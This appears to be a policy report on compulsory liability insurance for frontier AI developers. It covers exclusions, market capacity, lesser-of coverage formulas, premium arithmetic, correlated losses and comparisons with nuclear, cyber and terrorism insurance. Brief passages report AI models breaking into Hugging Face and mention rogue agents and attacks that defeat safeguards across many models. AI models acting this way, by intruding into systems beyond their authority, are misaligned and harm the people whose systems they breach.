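Some exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a delivery van hit a pedestrian and her lawyer alleged that AI software had planned the route, the insurer could cite the exclusion even if the allegation were wrong. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output also removes far more coverage than one for claims "for" a particular loss.

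Other insurers still cover AI losses, but up to a fraction of the policy limit. A company with $20 million of cyber cover might have only $1 million for losses involving AI.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a table in October 2025 showing whether eight kinds of corporate policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, CSIS counts 13 in which coverage is available, nine in which it is limited and 90 in which it is excluded. The risks that companies could still insure included bodily injury and property damage from a defective AI product.

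The next exclusions concern AI agents. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting them, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. After that incident, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define a "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

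### Insurers that sell cover for AI

A small market has appeared for policies that name AI as a covered risk. Armilla AI, backed by two Lloyd's of London syndicates, covers inaccurate output, poor performance and regulatory violations up to $25 million. AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees a target accuracy with its customer and pays if the model falls below it. This is closer to a product warranty than to cover for injured third parties. The British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

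Most of this cover seems designed for businesses that use AI. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy does apply to companies that develop their own models, but it pays for things such as corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, none of which is a mass-casualty event. The amounts are also small for a frontier developer, which would need 40 policies of $50 million to reach $2 billion.

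Bloomberg Law points out gaps in the specialist policies too. Some cover only listed models used for their listed purposes, so a developer that releases a new model mid-year would have to add it to the policy. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its outputs, so that exclusion could leave almost everything a frontier developer makes uncovered.

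### What is known about OpenAI's and Anthropic's cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a second person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower, but everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses. So $300 million is best treated as an upper estimate of what one developer held a year ago.

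Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement for a share offering on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In it, Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes a warning that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". This wording is close to the test in the Price-Anderson Act. If a lesser-of formula were in force, Anthropic could cite these public warnings to argue for a low requirement.

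These warnings are weak evidence about the insurance market. Companies selling shares list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an academic who studies share offerings saying that long lists are common. The warnings also give no figure for the coverage Anthropic has bought or could buy.

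Firmer evidence comes from Anthropic's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it used for training. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover the full amount. Anthropic paid $300 million during 2025 and still had a $1.2 billion liability in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The settlement of this one ordinary lawsuit, in which nobody was hurt, was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover.

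Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a company that pays $2 million a year can generally recover no more than $2 million. Copyright claims are an exception, because the main developers promise to reimburse customers for them. These contracts do not bind third parties, who are the people a mandate would mainly protect.

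### How much insurers might offer a frontier developer

Trout gives the most specific estimate of what the market could supply. Based on talks with insurers, he estimates that a frontier developer could get a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate. Talks with insurers are also not binding offers, and an insurer discussing a new product may exaggerate its appetite or its caution. But his figures are in the same range as OpenAI's reported policy, and they are consistent with the public statement by Aon's Kevin Kalinich that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for companies that make models.

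At a premium rate of 8%, the middle of Trout's range, insurers want $24 million a year for $300 million of AI liability cover. That is roughly 36 times the $660,000 that the same limit would cost at the rate nuclear operators paid in 2025, about 22 cents per $100.

Insurers have the money to offer more. Trout notes that the largest single policies for airlines and nuclear operators reach the low billions of dollars, and that some companies combine policies for a total he puts at no more than $20 billion. US property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of surplus. Members of the US nuclear pool were willing to lose about 0.1% of their surplus at one site. If all those property and liability insurers risked the same share on frontier AI, capacity would be about $1.1 billion.

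Insurers hold back partly because many losses could occur at once. A nuclear accident happens in one place, but Kalinich fears that a single AI provider's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An insurer that covers both a developer and hundreds of businesses using its model could face claims under all of those policies at the same time. It has to count all of that exposure when deciding how much coverage to offer the developer.

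### A $2 billion requirement in three markets

Suppose a legislature copies the formula for nuclear clean-up and sets the fixed sum at $2 billion. If M is what private insurers offer at reasonable cost, each developer must carry

min($2 billion, M)

In the first market, insurers offer $2.5 billion. The fixed sum is smaller, so the developer must buy $2 billion.

In the second, they offer $300 million at 8%. The developer must buy all of it, for $24 million a year. If its model causes a $5 billion loss, the policy pays 6%. The other $4.7 billion falls on the developer, if it can pay, and otherwise on the victims.

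In the third case, the limit and the price stay the same, but the policy excludes cyberattacks and biological harm. The developer has still met its duty because it bought all the cover on offer, but the insurer owes nothing if the developer's model helps someone release a dangerous virus.

| What insurers offer | Required cover | Paid on a $5 billion loss from another cause | Paid on a $5 billion cyberattack or biological attack |
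|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion, no relevant exclusions | $2 billion | $2 billion (40%) | $2 billion (40%) |
| $300 million, no relevant exclusions | $300 million | $300 million (6%) | $300 million (6%) |
| $300 million, excluding cyber and biological harm | $300 million | $300 million (6%) | Nothing |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The third market is probably the closest to the real one. The two causes it excludes are among the three that could justify halting a model under Anthropic's draft bill. A legislature that specified only the $2 billion amount and the market test could end up requiring insurance that excludes the events that led it to act.

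### Who measures the market

The nuclear clean-up rule does not specify who decides how much insurance is "generally available". This gap matters little while one company sells the cover and seems to offer enough. AI has no single established insurer whose stated maximum could determine that amount.

If the developer certifies how much cover is available, it has a reason to find little. It could approach a few cautious insurers, disclose as little as possible about its safety testing and cite their refusals. A broker knows the market better but works for the developer. An insurer that sells AI cover would be setting the demand for its own product.

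A regulator could avoid most of this by asking for offers directly. Each year it could publish a standard policy, ask insurers and reinsurers in the United States, London and Bermuda how much they would write and at what price, and add up the amounts. This resembles the launch rules, under which the FAA determines how much insurance the world market offers. The regulator would need staff who understand insurance, and insurers might still decline to quote for models they have not examined.

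The regulator would also have to decide whether to measure the coverage available to each developer or to all of them together. Suppose insurers will risk $600 million on frontier AI in total, because they fear that one kind of attack could work against several companies' models. Two developers buy $300 million each, leaving none for a third. If the requirement depends on what the third company can buy, it would not have to carry any insurance. If it depends on what is generally available, the requirement might be $300 million, which the third company cannot get. Dividing the total equally among five developers would give each $120 million, but the regulator would have to publish that figure before anyone bought a policy.

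A test based on what insurers offer each company would also excuse careless companies, which most need watching. Insurers might sell $300 million of cover to a developer with good security but refuse one with poor security. The words "generally available" avoid this problem because they refer to the whole market. A developer that insurers turned down would still be subject to the $300 million requirement and would have to improve its security, put up its own money or stop.

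### What counts as reasonable cost

Nuclear insurance costs about 0.2% of the limit, so nobody has needed to define "reasonable cost". At 8%, a developer could argue that a price 36 times the nuclear rate is plainly unreasonable, which would bring its requirement down to zero.

A drafter could compare the premium with the developer's revenue instead. A $24 million premium is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 24% for one that takes in $100 million. A ceiling of 1% would still require the large company to insure but would exempt the small one, even though the small one is much less able to pay damages itself.

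Comparing the premium with the expected loss would be better in principle, because a high price is reasonable for a high risk. If a full $300 million loss has a 5% chance each year, the expected loss is $15 million and a premium of $24 million is not excessive. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $300,000 and the premium is 80 times as much. But nobody can yet say which probability is closer to the truth.

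A simple ceiling on price leaves unclear whether it applies to each layer of cover or to the average price, and lawyers could argue over that for months. Higher layers normally cost less per dollar of cover because losses reach them less often, but suppose capacity is so scarce that each layer costs more than the one below. Insurers offer the first $300 million at 8%, the next $200 million at 15% and another $500 million at 30%, and the legal ceiling on a reasonable price is 12%. If the ceiling applies to each layer, the developer must buy $300 million of cover. If it applies to the average price, the developer must buy the first two layers, which together cost $54 million for $500 million of cover, or 10.8%. The third layer would not be required, because it would raise the average to 20.4%.

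A ceiling on the average price seems the better choice in a thin market, because developers would have to buy more cover without facing an unlimited price. The legislature would still have to pick the percentage, and insurers might start to quote just under it.

### Which exclusions to bar

A law could forbid insurers from excluding the harms it is meant to cover. The FAA only requires a launch policy to list its exclusions, but the government covers the usual ones. If an AI law required only a list and the government did not cover the excluded harms, neither insurance nor the government would pay the victims of those harms.

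Barring exclusions can reduce the amount on offer. Suppose insurers will sell $300 million of cover that excludes cyber and biological harm, but only $50 million without those exclusions. Let s be the share of very large losses that come from the excluded causes. The bigger policy pays $300 million on the other losses, so on average it pays

(1 − s) × $300 million

per loss, while the smaller policy always pays $50 million. The two are equal when s is five-sixths. Unless more than 83% of very large losses come from cyber or biological causes, victims as a group would do better with the exclusions.

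That comparison considers only compensation, but insurance can also provide outside scrutiny. An insurer that excludes biological harm has no reason to check how well a model refuses to help make a virus. Cover of $50 million without exclusions may therefore bring more scrutiny than $300 million with them.

The law could also apply the market test separately to each named harm, such as cyberattacks, biological harm and loss of control over a model. For each, it would require $2 billion of coverage or the amount available on the market, whichever is less. A developer might then have to carry $100 million for cyberattacks and nothing for biological harm. The gap in coverage would at least be public, and the legislature could decide whether to fill it.

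### How often to reset the sum

Like the nuclear clean-up figure, a fixed sum of $2 billion would lose value to inflation. At 3% inflation, it would be worth about $1.1 billion in today's money after 20 years. Automatic indexing would be a simple fix for that part of the problem.

The market figure could be reset yearly to match renewals, since liability policies usually last a year, but AI changes faster than that. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to check whether a policy covers the more capable systems they might deploy before it expires. A law could require a developer to confirm its cover before it trains or releases each new frontier model. Nuclear operators get 60 days to restore lapsed cover. That would be a long time to run an uninsured model, but a shorter period might leave a developer no time to find another insurer.

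### When insurers refuse

The lesser-of formula is weak because it requires less cover when the market offers less. Insurers offer less when they think a risk has grown or when they understand it less, which is when the public most needs protection. Suppose the market offers $300 million of cover, an AI agent causes a $2 billion loss, and every insurer excludes agents at the next renewal. The required cover for that kind of harm is then zero, and the developer can lawfully release a more capable agent without insurance for such harm.

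A legislature can prevent this with a floor. If the floor is $250 million, the requirement becomes

max($250 million, min($2 billion, M))

so a developer owes $250 million even if insurers offer nothing. It would have to meet the floor with something other than insurance, such as a bank guarantee or money in escrow. Anthropic, which CBS News reports could be worth more than $1 trillion, would barely notice $250 million. A start-up might be unable to find it.

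Another approach keeps the full $2 billion requirement however little insurance is available, but lets developers make up the difference from their own resources, as nuclear plant operators and rocket companies may. If insurers offered only $300 million, the developer would have to secure the other $1.7 billion itself. Victims would be much better protected than under the bare formula. But no insurer would examine the risk behind that $1.7 billion, so that portion would do less to price the danger.

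The strictest option is a fixed sum with no market test and no alternative to insurance. If the law requires $2 billion of cover and insurers offer only $300 million, no developer can comply, however careful it is. If the law also makes insurance a condition of training models, developers must stop training. CSIS observes that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited.

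The basic economic model of compulsory insurance supports stopping an activity if nobody will accept its risk for any price its owner can pay, but the model assumes that insurers charge roughly the expected loss. An insurer may refuse to quote because it lacks data or dislikes risking so much on one event. It also receives none of the benefits if the technology turns out well. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957 and chose to cap liability and provide government money instead of waiting for insurers.

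A fixed sum without a market test also gives insurers power over the whole industry. If only two companies were willing to sell the cover, each could raise its price or leave, and developers would have to accept the terms or shut down. A legislature that wants to pause AI development until it is safer should probably do so through a law about AI development, where it can debate the conditions for lifting the pause, because an insurance rule would leave underwriters to decide when to lift it.

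### A broad, shallow mandate or a narrow, deep one

Trout prefers a "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance requirement to a "broad, shallow and permissive" one. The broad version would cover many kinds of AI harm up to a modest limit and leave developers largely free to choose who insures them. The narrow version would cover only catastrophic risks, with high limits, and would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns. He hopes this would lead to a specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally one they own together.

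He argues that broad cover adds little, because customers already avoid products that fail often and lawsuits already punish small accidents. Insurance could make more difference for catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, since they can't take their business elsewhere.

This reasoning is persuasive about where extra cover would be most useful, but it is less clear that anyone would supply it. If the existing market fails much above $500 million, a mandate for many billions needs new insurers or investors. Exclusions in ordinary policies may help a little, as they did for the nuclear pool. Cyber insurance also grew after insurers excluded hacking from general policies, but CSIS estimates that this took about 20 years.

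The point at which cover starts matters as much as its upper limit. Trout describes one version that starts after a fairly small deductible and another, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil prefers, that starts only after the developer has used up its own assets. Weil's version limits moral hazard because the company loses everything before the insurer pays. But such a policy would hardly ever pay out for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the insurer would have little reason to watch that company closely.

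The lesser-of formula fits the broad, shallow design much better than the narrow, deep one. A developer could meet a broad duty today with $300 million of general cover full of exclusions. If a narrow duty applied only to the catastrophes that insurers exclude, the available amount would be close to zero, and so would the requirement. A legislature that wants deep cover for catastrophes therefore has to set at least a minimum amount itself and arrange for someone to provide the cover.

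## Pricing the cover with few recorded losses

A legislature can decide how much cover a developer needs, but an insurer still has to price it. Nuclear insurers have relied on judgement for decades because they have had few claims to study. An insurer covering a frontier developer would have even fewer, and the risk changes much faster than the risk from a reactor.

### The tests of insurability

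Trout takes the usual tests of insurability from a guide to insurance written for US regulators. A risk is easier to insure if many similar customers face it independently, if losses are accidental, if each loss has a definite time, place, amount and cause, if the insurer can calculate the chance of a loss, and if customers can afford the premium. An AI catastrophe does badly on most of these tests, unlike a house fire, which does well on all of them.

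There are too few frontier developers for losses to average out as they do for an insurer with a million houses, which knows roughly how many will burn in a year. An insurer with five developers will probably pay nothing for years and then owe a full policy limit. The developers also share methods, suppliers and weaknesses, so their losses may not be independent.

No developer wants its model to cause a disaster, so most losses would be accidental from the developer's point of view. But a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid acts deliberately and will try another method if the first stops working, so the number of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

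Whether a loss is definite depends on the disaster. In the July 2026 break-ins, the developers' records made the cause fairly clear. If a terrorist released a virus, investigators might never learn whether an AI model had helped design it, and people in many countries could fall ill over several years.

Nobody can yet calculate the chance of an AI loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes AI risk as a case of Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the probabilities are unknown. The paper's classification also suggests a limit to the nuclear comparison. It treats a nuclear accident as a fairly simple risk with long-lasting effects, whereas AI can cause every type of harm, from the defamation of one person to a financial crisis. An AI insurer therefore cannot concentrate on a few kinds of accident, as a nuclear insurer can.

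Trout estimates a premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, compared with a usual 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology errors and omissions insurance. Even the bottom of his range is twelve times the top of the usual cyber range. The largest developers could afford that, but a start-up might not be able to.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply six similar tests to eight AI risks in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They judge that hallucination (a model's false output) passes all six, since one business's loss is usually independent of another's and a contract can cap it. They find that the breakdown of a model shared by many businesses fails three tests, because the losses happen at the same time, their total has no clear upper bound, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

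These marks are the researchers' judgements about businesses that use a model, and two of them change for the developer's own policy. The lack of an upper bound on losses matters less because the policy limit caps what the insurer can lose. Leung and colleagues see little moral hazard because users do not control the shared model, but the developer does, so moral hazard is a bigger concern for its policy.

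Baruch Berliner, who set out a standard list of insurability criteria in 1982, recognised that insurability also depends on the insurer's appetite for risk. A company with plenty of capital and little other exposure to AI might accept a risk that another company refuses. US insurers covered reactors in the 1950s, though only for small amounts. Failing the tests is therefore a reason to expect low limits and high prices for AI, but some insurers may still sell cover.

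### What goes into a premium

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses, and a charge for uncertainty and for the capital that backs the policy. Suppose a developer buys a $500 million policy that pays either nothing or the full limit each year.

| Yearly chance of a total loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | $5 million |
| 1 in 20 | $25 million |

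At 6% to 10% of a $500 million limit, the annual premium would be $30 million to $50 million. An insurer with no expenses or profit would break even if it paid the full limit about once every 17 years at the lower premium, or once every 10 years at the higher one. The loss record for AI is too short to rule out any frequency in that range.

If the insurer aimed for the usual payout of 40% to 60% of premiums, the same quotes would leave between $12 million and $30 million a year for claims, enough for one total loss every 17 to 42 years.

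Part of the price reflects underwriters' uncertainty about the risk, so it does not mean they expect a catastrophe every few decades. Suppose an insurer thinks the three chances in the table are equally likely. The average is about 2%, and the expected loss is $10.2 million. More than four-fifths of that loss comes from the 1-in-20 estimate, so the price depends largely on the most pessimistic estimate, even though the insurer thinks it is probably wrong. Trout notes that insurers normally price new risks cautiously, partly because they are also unsure what the policy wording will turn out to cover.

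An insurer could correct such a price only slowly as it gained experience. Suppose five developers, whose losses are independent, go ten years without a total loss. The chance of this record would be 8% if the true yearly risk for each developer were 1 in 20, 61% if it were 1 in 100, and 95% if it were 1 in 1,000. The insurer could nearly dismiss the highest estimate, and its expected loss would fall to about $3.3 million a year for each policy. But it would still have little idea which of the other two estimates was right, although expected claims would be ten times higher at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 1,000.

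### When one failure hits several developers

Suppose one insurer sells each of the five developers a $500 million policy, and each policy has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay $25 million a year whether or not the losses are independent, but independence affects how likely several losses are to occur in the same year.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure hits all five |
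|---|---|---|
| Average payout per year | $25 million | $25 million |
| Chance of at least one claim | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more claims | About 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of five claims | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Probable maximum loss, once in 250 years | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

A shared failure could be a trick that defeats the safeguards on every company's models, or a flaw in software that they all use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists examples of both. The attacks that spread most easily have so far appeared only in researchers' demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

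Changes in the law could also make losses rise together. If an appeal court widened developers' liability, every policy in the pool would become more expensive to honour at once. According to the same report, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. This risk is serious for AI because legislatures and courts are still deciding what developers owe.

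The extra danger makes insurance more expensive through the cost of capital. Suppose the insurer holds enough capital to pay its once-in-250-years loss, investors want 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, and expenses take 10% of the premium. The premium for each developer is then

(expected loss + 8% × capital per policy) ÷ 0.9

If failures are independent, the insurer needs $500 million of capital for all five policies, or $100 million per policy. The premium is ($5 million + $8 million) ÷ 0.9, or about $14 million. If a failure is shared, the insurer needs $500 million per policy, and the premium is ($5 million + $40 million) ÷ 0.9, or $50 million. That is 10% of the limit, the top of Trout's range, for a risk with a 1% chance. Insurers may therefore quote a high premium because they think several catastrophes would come at once, even if they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

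The premium may also barely fall when a developer makes its models safer. If the insurer insists on holding enough money to pay all five policies whatever the odds, cutting the chance of a loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the premium from $50 million to $45 million. A developer that made its models ten times safer would therefore save only a tenth of its premium. This would be true even if the insurer could measure the improvement perfectly, which weakens the case for a mandate.

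How much capital the insurer needs depends on how much of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, which nobody has measured. If half of each developer's 1% risk does, the once-in-250-years loss is still $2.5 billion, but it is back to $500 million if the share is only a tenth.

Correlation also slows learning about the risk. If five developers can only fail together, a decade provides only ten years of evidence instead of fifty. If the true annual risk were 1 in 20, there would be a 60% chance of ten years without a loss, so such a decade would be weak evidence against even the most pessimistic estimate.

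An insurer may also cover businesses that use the developers' models, so one failure could cause many losses at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. The risk is smaller because each developer offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with another supplier. The paper considers the risk low or manageable through exclusions today, but expects this to change quickly.

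### Modelling a loss that has not happened

When insurers enter a new market, they usually sell small policies, watch the claims and adjust. Trout calls this "wait and see". Competition can make the early prices too low, because an insurer may accept losses to win customers and collect data before its rivals do. If the risk is catastrophic, the first claim could ruin the insurer, so it tends either to leave the market or to model the risk in advance.

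One way is to build a causal model, which breaks a disaster into steps and estimates each one. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that criminals try to use a certain model to attack a power grid, a 10% chance that they get past its safeguards, and a 20% chance that the attack then works. The chance of the disaster is

50% × 10% × 20% = 1%

The method shows where extra safety would help, since a developer that halved the chance of getting past its safeguards would halve the risk. But errors in the three estimates also multiply. If each could be half or double the true figure, the risk could be anywhere from 0.125% to 8%, which on a $500 million policy is an expected loss of between $0.6 million and $40 million.

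Insurers also write scenarios, in which they describe one event in detail and add up the damage. A 2015 study for Lloyd's of London put the cost of a cyberattack on the US power grid as high as $1,024 billion over five years. Such a scenario estimates the size of a loss but not its probability. It is most useful for finding how many of an insurer's policies one event would trigger.

To estimate a probable maximum loss, the insurer needs both. It simulates thousands of possible years and finds the loss that only one year in 100, or one in 250, would exceed. For cyber insurance, Trout collects estimates that at first look wildly inconsistent:

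| Year | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Economic losses in the world's financial sector, once in 100 years | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured US losses, chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2023 | Insured US losses, once in 250 years | $30 billion |
| 2023 | US economic losses over five years, chosen scenarios | $1,100 billion |

He thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten after allowing for their different definitions. That is plausible for the two estimates of insured US losses, but he does not convert the others to a common basis. A tenfold difference would still decide whether a premium covers the risk. Insurers have sold cyber cover for several decades, so estimates for AI, which has few recorded losses, would probably vary more.

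*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls on insurers, specialist modelling companies and public bodies to produce similar scenarios for AI, including probable maximum losses and how claims would spread. Nobody systematically tracks some of the facts these scenarios would need, such as how many deployed agents depend on the same model, cloud provider or data source. The report also estimates that at most 50 people worldwide work full-time on studying failures among interacting AI agents.

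### Attempts to model AI losses

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines causal models with expert estimates. Experts take a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and imagine that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times in ten. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using that model could develop a particular type of malware.

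The experts first answer alone, then compare their reasoning and revise their estimates using a procedure called IDEA, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Once they have done this for several tasks, an insurer could test a new model on the benchmark and look up the corresponding probability without waiting for a loss.

Expert time is expensive, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used language models to simulate experts. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of human experts for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%.

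That is close, but the errors can still compound. If a risk is the product of three probabilities and each is 15% too low, the result is 39% too low. The researchers warn that the simulated experts may underestimate the total risk. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, which could make an insurer too confident. They sometimes estimated that an AI able to do a harder task would help criminals less than one limited to an easier task, which makes little sense. Above all, the comparison tests only whether the simulated experts agree with the human ones, and no record of actual losses shows that the humans were right.

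*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) makes a different proposal. It models AI subscriptions with capped use, and the losses it considers are mostly higher running costs, for example when a worse model needs more computation for every customer's task. For events that hit many customers at once, it suggests calculating a probable maximum loss and using copulas, which are formulas for how strongly separate losses tend to move together. The mathematics is well established, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how closely the losses are linked. According to the paper, the figures have to be borrowed from events such as cloud outages. These may be a fair guide to losses when an AI service stops working but are a poor guide to losses when a model helps someone make a weapon.

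*Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes closest to a method for setting actual prices. Its formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Here severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The last three factors raise or lower the price to reflect the system's design, the industry and the chance of simultaneous losses.

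Suppose a bank's AI agent handles a million customer conversations a year. One in 200,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $40,000, so expected claims are $200,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the financial sector and 1.1 for accumulation. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $293,000.

Since claims data are scarce, the report proposes estimating the probability of a loss from realistic tests of how often a system fails in normal use. It would estimate severity by combining the cost of similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as data breaches, with the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible.

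This should work reasonably well for the bank, because a tester can run hundreds of thousands of conversations and count the failures. It works much less well for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, a tester must run about three million tasks without one. Even if a red team finds no way to cause a catastrophe, one may still exist. To reach the $50 million premium in the example of five developers, an insurer would also need an accumulation factor of 9 instead of 1.1, and it could not use test results to check whether 9 was right.

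AIUC, Trout's employer, has also tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer to insure by comparing an index of incidents with an index of use for 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The company warns that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of harm. Public incident databases also rarely record what an incident cost.

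For a catastrophe policy, the cost of incidents matters more than their number, and cost seems to be rising while the number falls. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer that paid only for losses above $100 million would have learned almost nothing from the fall in minor incidents.

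### When the model changes during the policy

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then customers would have replaced the systems that caused the losses.

A single release can also raise the risk for everyone, including policyholders who don't use the new model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A cyber insurer that sold a policy in January had set its price before such a tool existed.

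Rapid change helps insurers in one way, because developers replace much of the software around AI every few months and often remove old flaws in the process. Hidden defects are therefore less likely to cause claims for decades, as asbestos did because it stayed in buildings and lungs. However, a virus designed with an old model would remain dangerous after the developer withdrew the model.

Forward-looking tests are the best available basis for pricing, since an insurer can run them on a new model before its release. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends repeating them often, for example every three months, and some existing standards already require this. But tests also go out of date. If experts have estimated the risk only up to the hardest task on a benchmark, and a model solves every task, the insurer knows the minimum level of risk but not the maximum. The experts then have to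 make new estimates using harder tasks, probably more often than the policy's annual renewal.

The insurer could reset the premium on a developer's own policy with each major release. This would keep the price closer to the risk, but the developer could no longer predict its insurance costs for the year. The insurer could also in effect veto a release by quoting a premium the developer couldn't afford.

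### Cyber insurance

The main evidence that insurers can price unfamiliar disasters comes from other lines of insurance. Trout studies cover for cyber risks, pandemics, terrorism and nuclear power. The nuclear premium record is consistent with several different views of the risk. Trout relies partly on loss ratios, the claims an insurer pays as a percentage of its premiums. A ratio above 90% suggests that prices were too low or claims unexpectedly high.

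Cyber insurers have mostly collected more in premiums than they paid in claims, even in a year with large attacks. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks spread around the world and caused insured losses of $60 million and $3 billion respectively. The loss ratio for US cyber insurance that year, meaning claims as a share of premiums, was 32.4%, lower than in the years before. Among insurers of the largest and most complex cyber risks, only about the worst 5% paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017. Even their loss ratios rarely exceeded 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two.

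In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide. Insurers faced an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion in claims, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

The exception was 2020 and 2021, when ransomware attacks surged, loss ratios climbed sharply and insurers quickly raised prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the gap in results between the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers and the worst grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to roughly their earlier levels.

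Trout blames this surge on COVID-19. People were frightened and easier to deceive, and companies had sent their staff home to work on poorly protected computers. He therefore attributes the losses to a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk.

### Pandemics and terrorism

Life insurers coped well with COVID-19. They knew a pandemic would bring more claims, had records of past epidemics to study, and in some countries had to hold capital against pandemic risk.

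Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did much worse. They had not expected governments to close shops and offices for months. Many believed that their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed. Trout gives no loss ratios for either group, so his comparison depends on how the companies fared overall.

Before September 2001, US insurers covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra cost. They had barely reacted to earlier attacks, at home and abroad, that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers owed $32.5 billion, then the largest insured loss in history. Because insurers had charged nothing for the risk, there is no meaningful ratio of losses to premiums.

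Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Some airlines could not fly and some building projects stopped, because their lenders required insurance they could no longer buy.

Companies have since built models of terrorist attacks. Underwriters told Trout they had little confidence in these models but preferred them to nothing. No attack on the scale of those in 2001 has tested the new prices.

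### Do insurers price the risks they recognise?

Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a risk adequately when they know it exists, even if they are unsure of its size, and fail badly when it never occurred to them. He adds that governments and financial markets did not foresee the 2001 attacks or the long lockdowns either. If he is right, insurers should now be able to price AI catastrophes adequately, because they are plainly aware of the risk.

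The conclusion is partly true, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because insurers often refuse to cover risks they recognise. They did this before 2000, when many people feared that computers would mishandle the new date, and they have filed thousands of AI exclusions. Their policies, and so their loss ratios, mostly reflect the risks they felt able to price. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes help explain cyber insurers' profits, and that policy limits similarly protect nuclear insurers.

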